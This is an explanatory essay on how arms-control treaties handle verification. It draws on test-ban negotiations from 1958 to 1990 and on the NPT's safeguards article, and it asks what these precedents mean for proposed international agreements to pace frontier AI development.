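# Is verification part of negotiating a treaty or a later stage? Arms-control precedents and AI pacing agreements

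## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states accept limits on the weapons they may build, test, deploy or keep. A state gives something up by accepting a limit, and it gains only if the other parties comply too. Verification is the process in which the parties gather evidence of one another's conduct and judge whether it complies with the agreement. The evidence may come from satellites, seismometers, data exchanges, seals on nuclear material or inspections of missile bases.

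Whether verification belongs to a treaty's negotiation or to a later stage is less obvious than it looks. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes two extremes. American and Soviet negotiators attached a 74-page protocol (a legally binding annex) on inspections alone to START I, the 1991 missile treaty. SORT, its 2002 successor, had no explicit verification provisions, and the parties relied on START I's measures.

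The question has come up again because of artificial intelligence. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow the most advanced AI development, in case the world needs them. States that wanted an agreement to slow development would have to decide whether to negotiate verification together with the limit, or agree on the limit first and work out verification later.

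### Part of the bargain, or part of the follow-up

The argument for treating verification as part of the negotiation is that a government that distrusts its rival wants to know, before it signs, what it will be able to see and what it will have to show. A cap on the rival's weapons is valuable if cheating would be discovered within weeks, but much less so if it could continue for years. Verification terms therefore partly determine what each side gains and gives up, and few governments will agree to a treaty before they know those terms.

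The case for treating verification as implementation is that leaders first decide whether they want a limit at all, and inspectors and procedures serve that decision. Nobody can inspect compliance with an obligation that does not yet exist. Arguments about access can also take over a negotiation if they start too early, even when the parties already agree on what to give up.

Few authors argue either view in these words, and they don't divide into two schools. The nearest thing to the bargain view comes from recent writing on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, claims only that the political feasibility of AI agreements "can hinge" on whether states can tell if others are complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries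 in limiting how large AI training runs can be, and it makes verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust one another. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking to Beijing but signing no formal limits where compliance is hard to verify, and it cites the vast secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran despite the biological weapons ban. This makes verification a condition of having a treaty at all, which is a stronger claim than that the parties should negotiate the two together.

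Less material supports treating verification as a later stage. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's course unit *Verification and implementation* groups the two subjects, but this is a way to organize a syllabus and hardly a theory of timing. Two other sources are more relevant because they accept that a treaty may have weak checks. In 2007 a panel of sixteen government experts, including American, Russian and Chinese officials, reached consensus on a report that forms the core of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008). The panel preferred agreements with properly elaborated verification, but added that where states cannot achieve that with confidence, they "may wish to consider proceeding with the agreement using other appropriate means". An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) similarly argued that if effective verification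 is out of reach, the US government should admit it, and can still pursue the agreement if it judges the agreement to be in the national interest. Both sources weaken the claim that no state will ever accept a limit it cannot check, but neither makes a case for leaving the checks until later.

### Monitoring, judgement and enforcement

Part of the confusion arises because "verification" has more than one definition. Experts in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs volume define it as collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses a narrower definition, in which "monitoring" is the gathering of data and "verification" involves a judgement that political leaders make about compliance. Under the experts' wider definition, verification includes both monitoring and the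 compliance judgement.

Different bodies can carry out the two parts. An international agency may inspect, but the UN experts leave ultimate responsibility for judging compliance with the states party to the treaty. According to The Foreign Service Journal, a US State Department bureau reviewed all available intelligence to prepare formal assessments of other countries' compliance, as Congress required by law.

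The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives the usual American test of how good verification evidence has to be. The United States has deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can therefore pass the test even though small violations might go undetected.

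Enforcement is what the other parties do once they have found a breach. It is separate from verification, though the two depend on each other. The UN experts argued that verification deters cheating only if violations have clear and assured consequences. They suggested advice and practical help for a state that has misread its obligations, and measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to action by the UN Security Council for deliberate violations that threaten other parties.

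### Where verification enters the life of a treaty

A treaty usually begins with exploratory talks, in which officials and scientists find out what might be possible. Research on verification can begin at this stage. From 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway developed practical procedures for checking the dismantlement of nuclear warheads without exposing secret designs, and a larger international partnership took up related problems in 2014. As Mayhew and colleagues note, verifiable global nuclear disarmament remains hypothetical, so these experts were working well ahead of any treaty that would use their results. A UN group of scientific and technical experts on the same subject should start work in 2027.

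Next, governments agree on a mandate, a short statement of what the negotiation is about. It need not mention verification, and governments have argued over whether it should in the case of a proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The parties then negotiate the limit and, if they choose, who may inspect what.

Signing a treaty fixes its text, but the text can leave questions about verification open. The states that adopted the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons postponed deciding which international authority would verify disarmament. In a 2000 agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium, the United States and Russia gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear facilities, a role in verification but left the detailed procedures for later.

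Ratification, the formal consent of each state under its own procedures, usually follows. In the United States it needs the approval of the Senate, where critics can question whether the treaty is verifiable enough. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission may settle procedures and build the inspectorate so that it is ready by entry into force, the date the treaty becomes binding. Monitoring can begin earlier. Much of the global network for detecting nuclear explosions under the 1996 test ban treaty already operates, although the treaty has never entered into force. On-site inspections cannot begin until it does.

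Most people picture the implementation stage, in which parties exchange data, inspectors visit sites, and a joint commission or an international organisation handles complaints. The last stage is review, in which the parties periodically ask whether the arrangements still work and may return to negotiation if they don't. For instance, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement with wider reporting duties and broader access.

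### Methods, terms and operations

Verification involves different work at each of these stages. Verification methods are techniques for detecting a breach. Verification terms are the agreed rules on who may check what, where, how often and with what access. Verification operations are the inspections, data exchanges and measurements that the parties or their inspectors carry out under those terms.

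Suppose two rivals, Avia and Bresta, want to cap their stocks of a certain missile at 200 each. Avia's satellites can photograph launchers in the open but not missiles inside sheds, so its engineers spend some years developing a tamper-proof tag and a scanner that can recognise a missile in its crate. This is work on methods, which needs no treaty and which Avia can do alone or with Bresta's scientists.

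Then the two governments negotiate. Bresta has 30 missile bases, and Avia worries that it might hide extra missiles at one of them. If Bresta allows five surprise visits a year, each to a different base that Avia picks at random, Avia has a one in six chance of visiting the right base in any year. With twenty visits, the chance is two in three, but Bresta fears that so many visits would teach Avia too much about its air defences. The number of visits is a term of the treaty, and it changes what the cap is worth to each government. If they cannot agree on a number, they may have to change the cap itself, perhaps by limiting launchers, which satellites can count. Similarly, in 1963, American and Soviet negotiators who could not agree on a number of inspections settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests.

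Suppose they do agree, and the treaty enters into force. Avia's inspectors visit a base where Bresta has declared 40 missiles, and count 43. The count is monitoring, and the visit is an operation. Avia's government then has to make a compliance judgement about whether the three extra missiles are training dummies, a clerical mistake or part of a hidden stockpile. It might conclude that Bresta has broken the treaty but that three missiles make no military difference. A decision to stop dismantling its own surplus in response would be enforcement.

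Avia's chief negotiator could say that her government would never have signed the treaty without verification, meaning the verification terms. The chief inspector, who uses the word for verification operations, could say that it began after the treaty entered into force. Both statements could be true. The engineers had been working on verification before either of them started their jobs.

Separating methods from terms is also useful in practice. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argues that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", whereas political progress can reverse almost overnight. If Avia and Bresta fall out before signature, they lose their agreement on visits but still have a working scanner. However, a good scanner does not settle how many visits Bresta will allow, and Mayhew and colleagues call verification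 "as much a political and negotiated construct as it is a technical one".

### What states have said in principle

Governments addressed the order of negotiation and verification in general terms in 1978, at the UN's first special session devoted to disarmament. In paragraph 31 of the *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly*, the UN General Assembly wrote that disarmament agreements "should provide for adequate measures of verification satisfactory to all parties concerned", which puts the verification terms inside the agreement. The same paragraph adds that the form of verification should depend on the purposes, scope and nature of each agreement, so negotiators need some idea of the limit before they can design the checks. In paragraph 92, the Assembly called for further work on verification methods and procedures in the context of disarmament negotiations.

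Ten years later, the UN Disarmament Commission went into more detail. Its *Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1988) records that it adopted a working group's recommendations by consensus. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reprints the sixteen resulting principles. Under principle 9, states should address verification arrangements "at the outset and at every stage of negotiations", which is the most direct answer they have given to the question.

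Other principles on the list complicate that answer. Principle 13 describes verification of compliance as something the parties do, or an organisation does with their consent, and there are no parties until there is an agreement. Under principle 12, states can determine whether specific methods are adequate only in the context of a particular agreement, which limits how much advance research can settle. Principle 8 calls for later review. The principles are reasonably consistent if we distinguish the terms of verification from its operations. States negotiate the terms from the start, the operations come afterwards, and revisions should be expected.

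The 2007 experts also recommended that, where circumstances allow, states define their obligations so that effective verification is possible. The limit therefore depends partly on what can be checked, as well as determining what checks are needed, as in paragraph 31. This is probably the best general reason for negotiating the limit and the checks together, though it doesn't prove that every detail must be ready at signature. These texts are all non-binding recommendations, and states have departed from them.

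### "Pacing", and the letter of July 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers, in one country or several, build AIs beyond a chosen level of capability. It lists a complete halt as one option, as a stopgap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says pacing would mean setting thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then giving companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing systems. An international pacing agreement is an agreement between states to moderate how fast frontier capabilities advance.

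The word "pacing" became widely used through an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and passed 1,200 soon afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

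Signing the open letter did not mean asking for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this explains much of the support, since people could sign without believing that the time to intervene had come. He quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wanted to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" and added that the world might never need to use it. Danny Sawyer of Google suspected that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

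Writers on AI pacing disagree about how much preparation it needs. Lifland and colleagues believe that Washington could already make American companies slow down with little setup, though preparation would make pacing more effective and less costly. Their claim concerns domestic regulation, where a government can order auditors into its own companies, whereas inspecting companies in another state requires that state's consent. Even so, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that foreign inspectors could probably verify quite detailed restrictions using monitoring systems the companies already run, and that the open question is political will. Fist and colleagues are more cautious and include verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" among the things to develop in advance.

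The Next Web quotes a harder objection from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs pace themselves. Better verification methods would address only the worry about undetected cheating, and would not give Beijing a reason to want the limit.

The statement does not contain the word "verification". "Technical tools" would presumably include methods for detecting a breach, and "governance tools" could extend to draft terms and the institutions to apply them, but the signatories did not define either phrase. Washington could fund research on methods in response to such a request, but it would need another government's agreement to set how many inspectors may enter a foreign data centre.

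## Nuclear test limits, 1958 to 1990

In 1958 the nuclear powers tried to settle verification methods before negotiating a treaty. Radioactive fallout had turned public opinion against nuclear tests, and both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about whether the ban or the controls should come first. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Moscow at first wanted to outlaw tests and set up controls afterwards, because inspections without a treaty commitment would help American spies. Washington wanted formal controls before anyone signed, since a closed society might test in secret. In 1957 the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to accept control posts before a ban.

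In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused at first, arguing that a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower answered that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that the ban was coming and the experts would fill in the details, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible.

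### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, the delegates spent the first two days on politics. The Soviet delegates wanted a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted on a purely technical agenda, and the Soviet government gave way.

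The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, which give off sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder and determined the size of the network. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 sites a year and the Americans at 100.

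The conference produced a design for the equipment, but the experts did not agree on what would trigger an inspection, which was the most contentious verification term. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### Telling a small test from an earthquake

If a bomb goes off deep enough underground, no debris reaches the surface and the only distant evidence is seismic waves. Earthquakes make seismic waves too, and about ten a day worldwide are comparable in size to Rainier, a 1957 test in Nevada. That 1.7-kiloton explosion was the only underground nuclear test the experts had data on.

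In 1958 the delegations accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every distant station should record an initial upward jolt. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at least some stations should record an initial downward jolt. The method therefore needs clear signals from several stations around the event, and the conference specified five. Background noise often hides the first movement from a small event, and if it hides the downward jolts, analysts can mistake an earthquake for an explosion.

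Political negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had set off more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 its chief delegate told his Soviet counterpart that, based on the results, the Geneva network could reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five, unless it had far more stations. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then argued that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large cavity, which would weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An official American panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

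The Soviet delegates refused to consider the Hardtack data because the seismometers differed from those the experts had specified. They also asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways of evading it. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the earthquakes indistinguishable from explosions were in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero. In 1959, however, the main effect of doing the technical work early was that the Soviet side regarded the experts' numbers as settled after the American side had stopped believing them.

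### Three inspections or seven

Over the next four years the dispute narrowed to the number of inspections. In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, with roughly twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the magnitude limit but not the number of inspections. It proposed three inspections that August and withdrew the idea in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By then it had resumed testing after a three-year pause.

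The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more flexible. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December, dropping his absolute opposition to inspections and offering two or three a year. The Americans lowered their demand to between eight and ten, and by February 1963 to seven.

The American position changed partly because of better data. Seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 a year to about 170, after finding that the old figure was based on records from 1932 and 1936. This embarrassed the American delegation in Geneva. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) records the Romanian delegate quoting US officials on their own "monumental" error and accusing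 the West of hiding political aims behind a "so-called scientific screen".

The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first, as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* shows. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin wanted to start by fixing the inspection quota and the number and location of automatic seismic stations. He said the remaining questions would then be easy, and that technical discussions had blocked an agreement for almost five years. William Foster, who led the American side, replied that a number was worth little if the inspections could not take place. Kennedy wanted to set the quota aside and settle the conditions for inspections. The two sides also disagreed on the number of automatic stations, which were to be sealed and unmanned. The Soviet Union offered three on its territory, and the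 United States asked for ten and later seven.

On 13 March the American delegate in Geneva described his government's terms for an inspection. The United States and Britain would choose which Soviet events to inspect. A team led by one of their nationals, with about fourteen of their technical experts, could search up to 500 square kilometres by low-level flight and on foot, and drill if necessary. The Soviet Union could close off a sensitive defence installation, but the inspecting side could then cancel the visit without having it count against its quota. Moscow had not said whether it accepted any of these terms. Seven inspections on these terms might have been more useful to Washington than twenty that the host could obstruct, so the gap between three and seven understates how far apart the governments were.

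Neither number came from a formula. When a Soviet diplomat asked how extra stations would affect the quota, Foster doubted there was an exact quantitative relationship and said that political judgements came into play, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. An article on AI limits in War on the Rocks also treats both figures as judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

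### What a quota could catch

The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported figures from congressional hearings that March, which allow a rough estimate of what the two quotas were worth. The Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. That magnitude corresponded to an explosion of about two or three kilotons. American seismologists expected to identify 20 of these earthquakes definitely from their own network. Another 75 would show some signs of being earthquakes, and 75 would remain unidentified.

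If the Soviet Union carried out one hidden test in a year and it looked like the 75 unidentified earthquakes, there would be 76 suspicious events. If inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one, they would have a 3/76 chance of catching the test with three visits, or about 4%, and a 7/76 chance with seven, or about 9%. If the 75 half-identified events also counted as suspicious, the chances would fall to 2% and 5%.

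But a weapons programme would often need more than one test. If five of the 80 suspicious events were hidden tests, the chance that seven random visits would all miss them is (73 × 72 × 71 × 70 × 69) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76), or about 62%, so the chance of catching at least one is 38%. With three visits, the chance of catching at least one is 18%.

Inspectors would also have evidence to guide their choice of events. American officials told the hearings that they could rule out or downgrade many events because the locations were remote or under deep water, or because of intelligence reports. Data from the automatic stations would help too. If such clues eliminated 60 of the 75 earthquakes, a single hidden test would be one of 16 remaining candidates.

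| Assumption | Three visits | Seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden test, 75 unidentified earthquakes, random choice | 4% | 9% |
| Five hidden tests, same earthquakes, at least one caught | 18% | 38% |
| One hidden test, clues eliminate 60 earthquakes | 19% | 44% |

Practical problems lower these numbers. Foster pointed out that the United States would have to save one of the three inspections until almost the end of the year, presumably because a cheat could otherwise test freely once the quota had run out. An inspection of the right place could also fail, because the debris from a deep explosion stays in a small volume of rock. Inspectors would look for fresh tunnels or abandoned equipment, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet for proof.

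Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but neither quota came close to guaranteeing detection. A quota was useful mostly as a deterrent, since a government considering a series of secret tests would have to accept a substantial risk of exposure. But Senator Thomas Dodd, a leading critic, wrote that the absence of a guarantee against cheating was the "cardinal fact" about the proposed treaty, and a compromise at five inspections would hardly have changed his mind.

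### The treaty without inspectors

The eventual solution had been available since August 1962, when the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties. One banned all tests and included on-site inspection. The other, as the IAEA describes it, banned tests everywhere except underground, without inspection. The Soviet Union rejected both, but on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban, and this time he did not also insist on a pause in underground testing.

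Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried one last time for a comprehensive ban and had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their own seismologists were all away or unavailable. The negotiators then turned to the draft of a partial ban and initialled a treaty on 25 July. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

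The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Its five articles do not mention verification. The parties assumed they could rely on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state itself operates to check others without entering their territory. Western governments had long feared that any agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). They avoided the problem by narrowing the ban to tests that could be monitored without inspectors.

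Even this smaller limit could not be fully verified. In 1962 an American panel had concluded that tests in outer space or inland waters would be difficult to detect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification only with safeguards, including a better American ability to detect violations, so work on detection methods continued after signature.

Fallout dropped sharply, but the treaty did not cover underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development. States did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996.

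### The 150-kiloton limit

In March 1974 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban underground tests above a size they had not yet chosen. Edward Ifft, the deputy US negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that his delegation flew to Moscow expecting a few days of "technical discussions" and left five weeks later with a treaty. Scientists from both sides would argue their case at the blackboard during formal meetings.

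The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty drafted the verification terms before anyone had set the yield limit. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the text was complete and printed on special treaty paper, with a blank for the number. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev chose 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and signed the treaty on 3 July 1974.

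Nobody doubted that seismologists could detect explosions of that size. The difficulty was measuring them. The relation between an explosion's energy and the magnitude that distant stations record depends on the local rock and on the path the waves take. Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists later derived for two test sites, where m is magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada, in wet volcanic rock: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
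- The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Under these formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion registers a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet signal would estimate a yield of about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet test was three times the treaty limit. American analysts made some allowance for geology, but Ifft says that British analysts did so better and arrived at lower Soviet yields.

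The protocol signed with the treaty addressed this problem. Each side would test only at declared sites and would share details of the sites' geology, along with the yields and locations of some past tests for calibration. But these data were due only when the parties exchanged instruments of ratification. Accusations of Soviet cheating began to appear in the American press, and government scientists could not refute them because the measurements were consistent with yields above or below 150 kilotons. The accusations made it harder to ratify the treaty and so to obtain the calibration data needed to settle them.

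In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, but until 1990 they lacked the data exchange that, in Ifft's words, "everyone agreed was essential". He adds that nobody outside Russia seems to know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States may have done so by accident. The negotiators had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

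The two countries ended the impasse by agreeing on the order of negotiations. In 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was pressing for a complete test ban. President Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing if the two countries first fixed the verification terms of this treaty and its 1976 companion, which covered nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and Gorbachev agreed.

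The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX for measuring an explosion's yield. Engineers drill a hole near the one that holds the bomb and lower a cable into the new hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate of crushing shows the wave's speed, which depends on the yield when measured close to the explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side tried the method on a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists did so in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both governments were satisfied with the experiment.

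In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a new protocol to replace the 1974 one. It let the monitoring side use the cable method on any test above 50 kilotons, send inspectors to any test above 35 kilotons, and use three seismic stations in the other country. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after signature. The parties hardly used the new terms. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Americans monitored none because Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in 1991.

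### Obstacle or pretext

Many people at the time suspected that verification, the apparent obstacle to test limits for thirty years, was an excuse. In the United States, the loudest critics of the proposed checks also wanted the tests. Dodd complained that a ban would stop the country on the threshold of decisive discoveries. The physicist Edward Teller, who called the proposed controls inadequate, later opposed the 1963 treaty because he wanted to test in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford (2003), introducing declassified records, write that pressure on both sides for testing shaped that treaty. The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing its huge 1961 test series while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

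Some of the evidence points the other way. The United States reduced its demand from about twenty inspections to seven as estimates of unidentified earthquakes fell, which one would expect from a government with a real technical concern. The quick agreement in 1963 is weaker evidence because it fits either explanation. Negotiators finished in ten days once they dropped underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, but leaving those tests out also let both countries go on developing weapons.

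Detection methods improved during the 1960s, but no comprehensive test ban followed. Seismologists found that explosions produce surface waves about six times weaker, on average, than earthquakes with equally strong deep waves. By the end of the decade, this and other techniques had given them the capability that Washington had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network. By 1973 the Congressional Record carried an argument in the Senate that on-site inspections now added "very little", and only for explosions of up to a few kilotons. Ifft says that in 1974 the United States still resisted a comprehensive ban over verification, but also over the reliability of its stockpile, which better detection could not address.

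Verification was therefore probably a real obstacle to a comprehensive ban in 1963, when the better technique was not yet established, but much less of one by the 1970s. Even in 1963 it was not the only obstacle. Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive treaty would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections.

The Threshold Test Ban is a more mixed case. The uncertainty about yields was real and scientists had warned of it, but both governments tolerated it from 1976 to 1990. The treaty also had few supporters in Washington. Supporters of testing saw it as a step towards a complete ban, and many arms control advocates saw it as a diversion from one. Reagan had cancelled talks on a comprehensive ban before he proposed fixing the protocol. His negotiators spent years on the protocol and solved the measurement problem, but during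 that time he did not have to discuss ending tests.

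## Two treaties that left verification for later: nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons

In the 1960s, while American and Soviet diplomats were failing to agree on inspections for underground tests, they were also negotiating a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made inspection compulsory but left the detailed rules for later. Governments agreed on those rules about a year after the treaty became binding. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which followed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors. More than fifty years after it became binding, governments are still discussing whether to negotiate inspection rules.

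Under the NPT, states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to pass such weapons on, and all other members promise not to acquire them. The checks on the second promise are called safeguards. IAEA inspectors compare each country's records of its uranium and plutonium with what they can measure, to see whether any has left civilian use.

### The blank Article III

The earlier Soviet draft did not mention safeguards, according to an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025), and Soviet diplomats were still willing to omit them in late 1966. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, urged Washington to keep pressing for them, because the treaty was a chance to spread IAEA inspection across the world. The Senate also favoured compulsory safeguards so strongly that it might have rejected a treaty without them.

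The main obstacle was Euratom, the organisation through which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg inspected their own nuclear industries. The United States regarded Euratom's inspections as equivalent to the IAEA's, but the Soviet Union said they amounted to allies inspecting one another. Euratom's members feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that a second set of inspections would break up their organisation. France, which had nuclear weapons, would be exempt, and this would give it an advantage over its five partners.

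In early 1967, American negotiators first proposed that non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards "as soon as practicable", which was too weak for the Soviets and still alarmed the Europeans. In March they proposed giving Euratom and the IAEA three years to agree on how one would check the other's work, after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The Euratom countries rejected this "guillotine" clause, so the Americans adopted a German version that kept the three-year period but removed the automatic application of IAEA safeguards. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, rejected this version on 25 April.

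On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva, with Article III left blank. Time noted that the gap was easy to overlook in the general enthusiasm. President Johnson (1967) did not mention it in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*. He said that the treaty had to provide "adequate protection against the corruption of the peaceful atom" and that he was convinced the draft would do so, although Article III, which was meant to provide that protection, did not yet exist.

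Leaving Article III blank let other governments start negotiating the rest of the text, and the blank lasted less than five months. Roshchin wanted an early agreement on safeguards to make the treaty easier to defend at the UN General Assembly, according to a note published with the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. Foster was going through the loopholes in the Soviet version of the article. On 18 January 1968 the two countries submitted a full draft, including Article III, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

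The treaty therefore had no blank articles when states signed it. The negotiators left Article III, the hardest, until last, which is an ordinary bargaining technique. Their decision to finish it without specifying what inspectors could do was more unusual.

### What the article required

The final text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA accepting safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Negotiations had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force on 5 March 1970, and each agreement had to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The original parties therefore had to start negotiating by 1 September 1970 and have agreements in force by about March 1972. Any state that joined later had to start negotiating by the day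 it joined.

A second paragraph bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. A country that refused inspectors would lose its foreign suppliers if they complied with this rule.

The treaty avoids the Euratom dispute by not mentioning Euratom. States may conclude their agreements "either individually or together with other States", so the Euratom countries could negotiate with the IAEA as a bloc, and the Soviet Union did not have to endorse their inspectors. Article III also requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic development or international cooperation.

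The negotiators thus fixed the obligation to accept inspection, the material it covered and the body responsible before signature. They left open how often inspectors could visit, which buildings they could enter and what records they could demand. The nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept any safeguards. The Soviet Union adamantly refused to have them on its territory, and the United States concluded that it could do nothing more about the charge that the treaty was discriminatory if it wanted a treaty at all.

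### Writing the rules in Vienna

The IAEA had been inspecting for some years by then. Founded in 1957, it carried out its first inspection at a Norwegian research reactor in 1962 and adopted rules that covered large reactors in 1965 (Roehrlich 2018, *Negotiating Verification*). But these rules applied only to particular facilities, for instance where a country had received the agency's help. Under the treaty, the IAEA had to cover a country's entire civilian nuclear industry. On the day the treaty entered into force, the agency's chief inspector warned journalists not to expect a worldwide net of safeguards by the following Monday.

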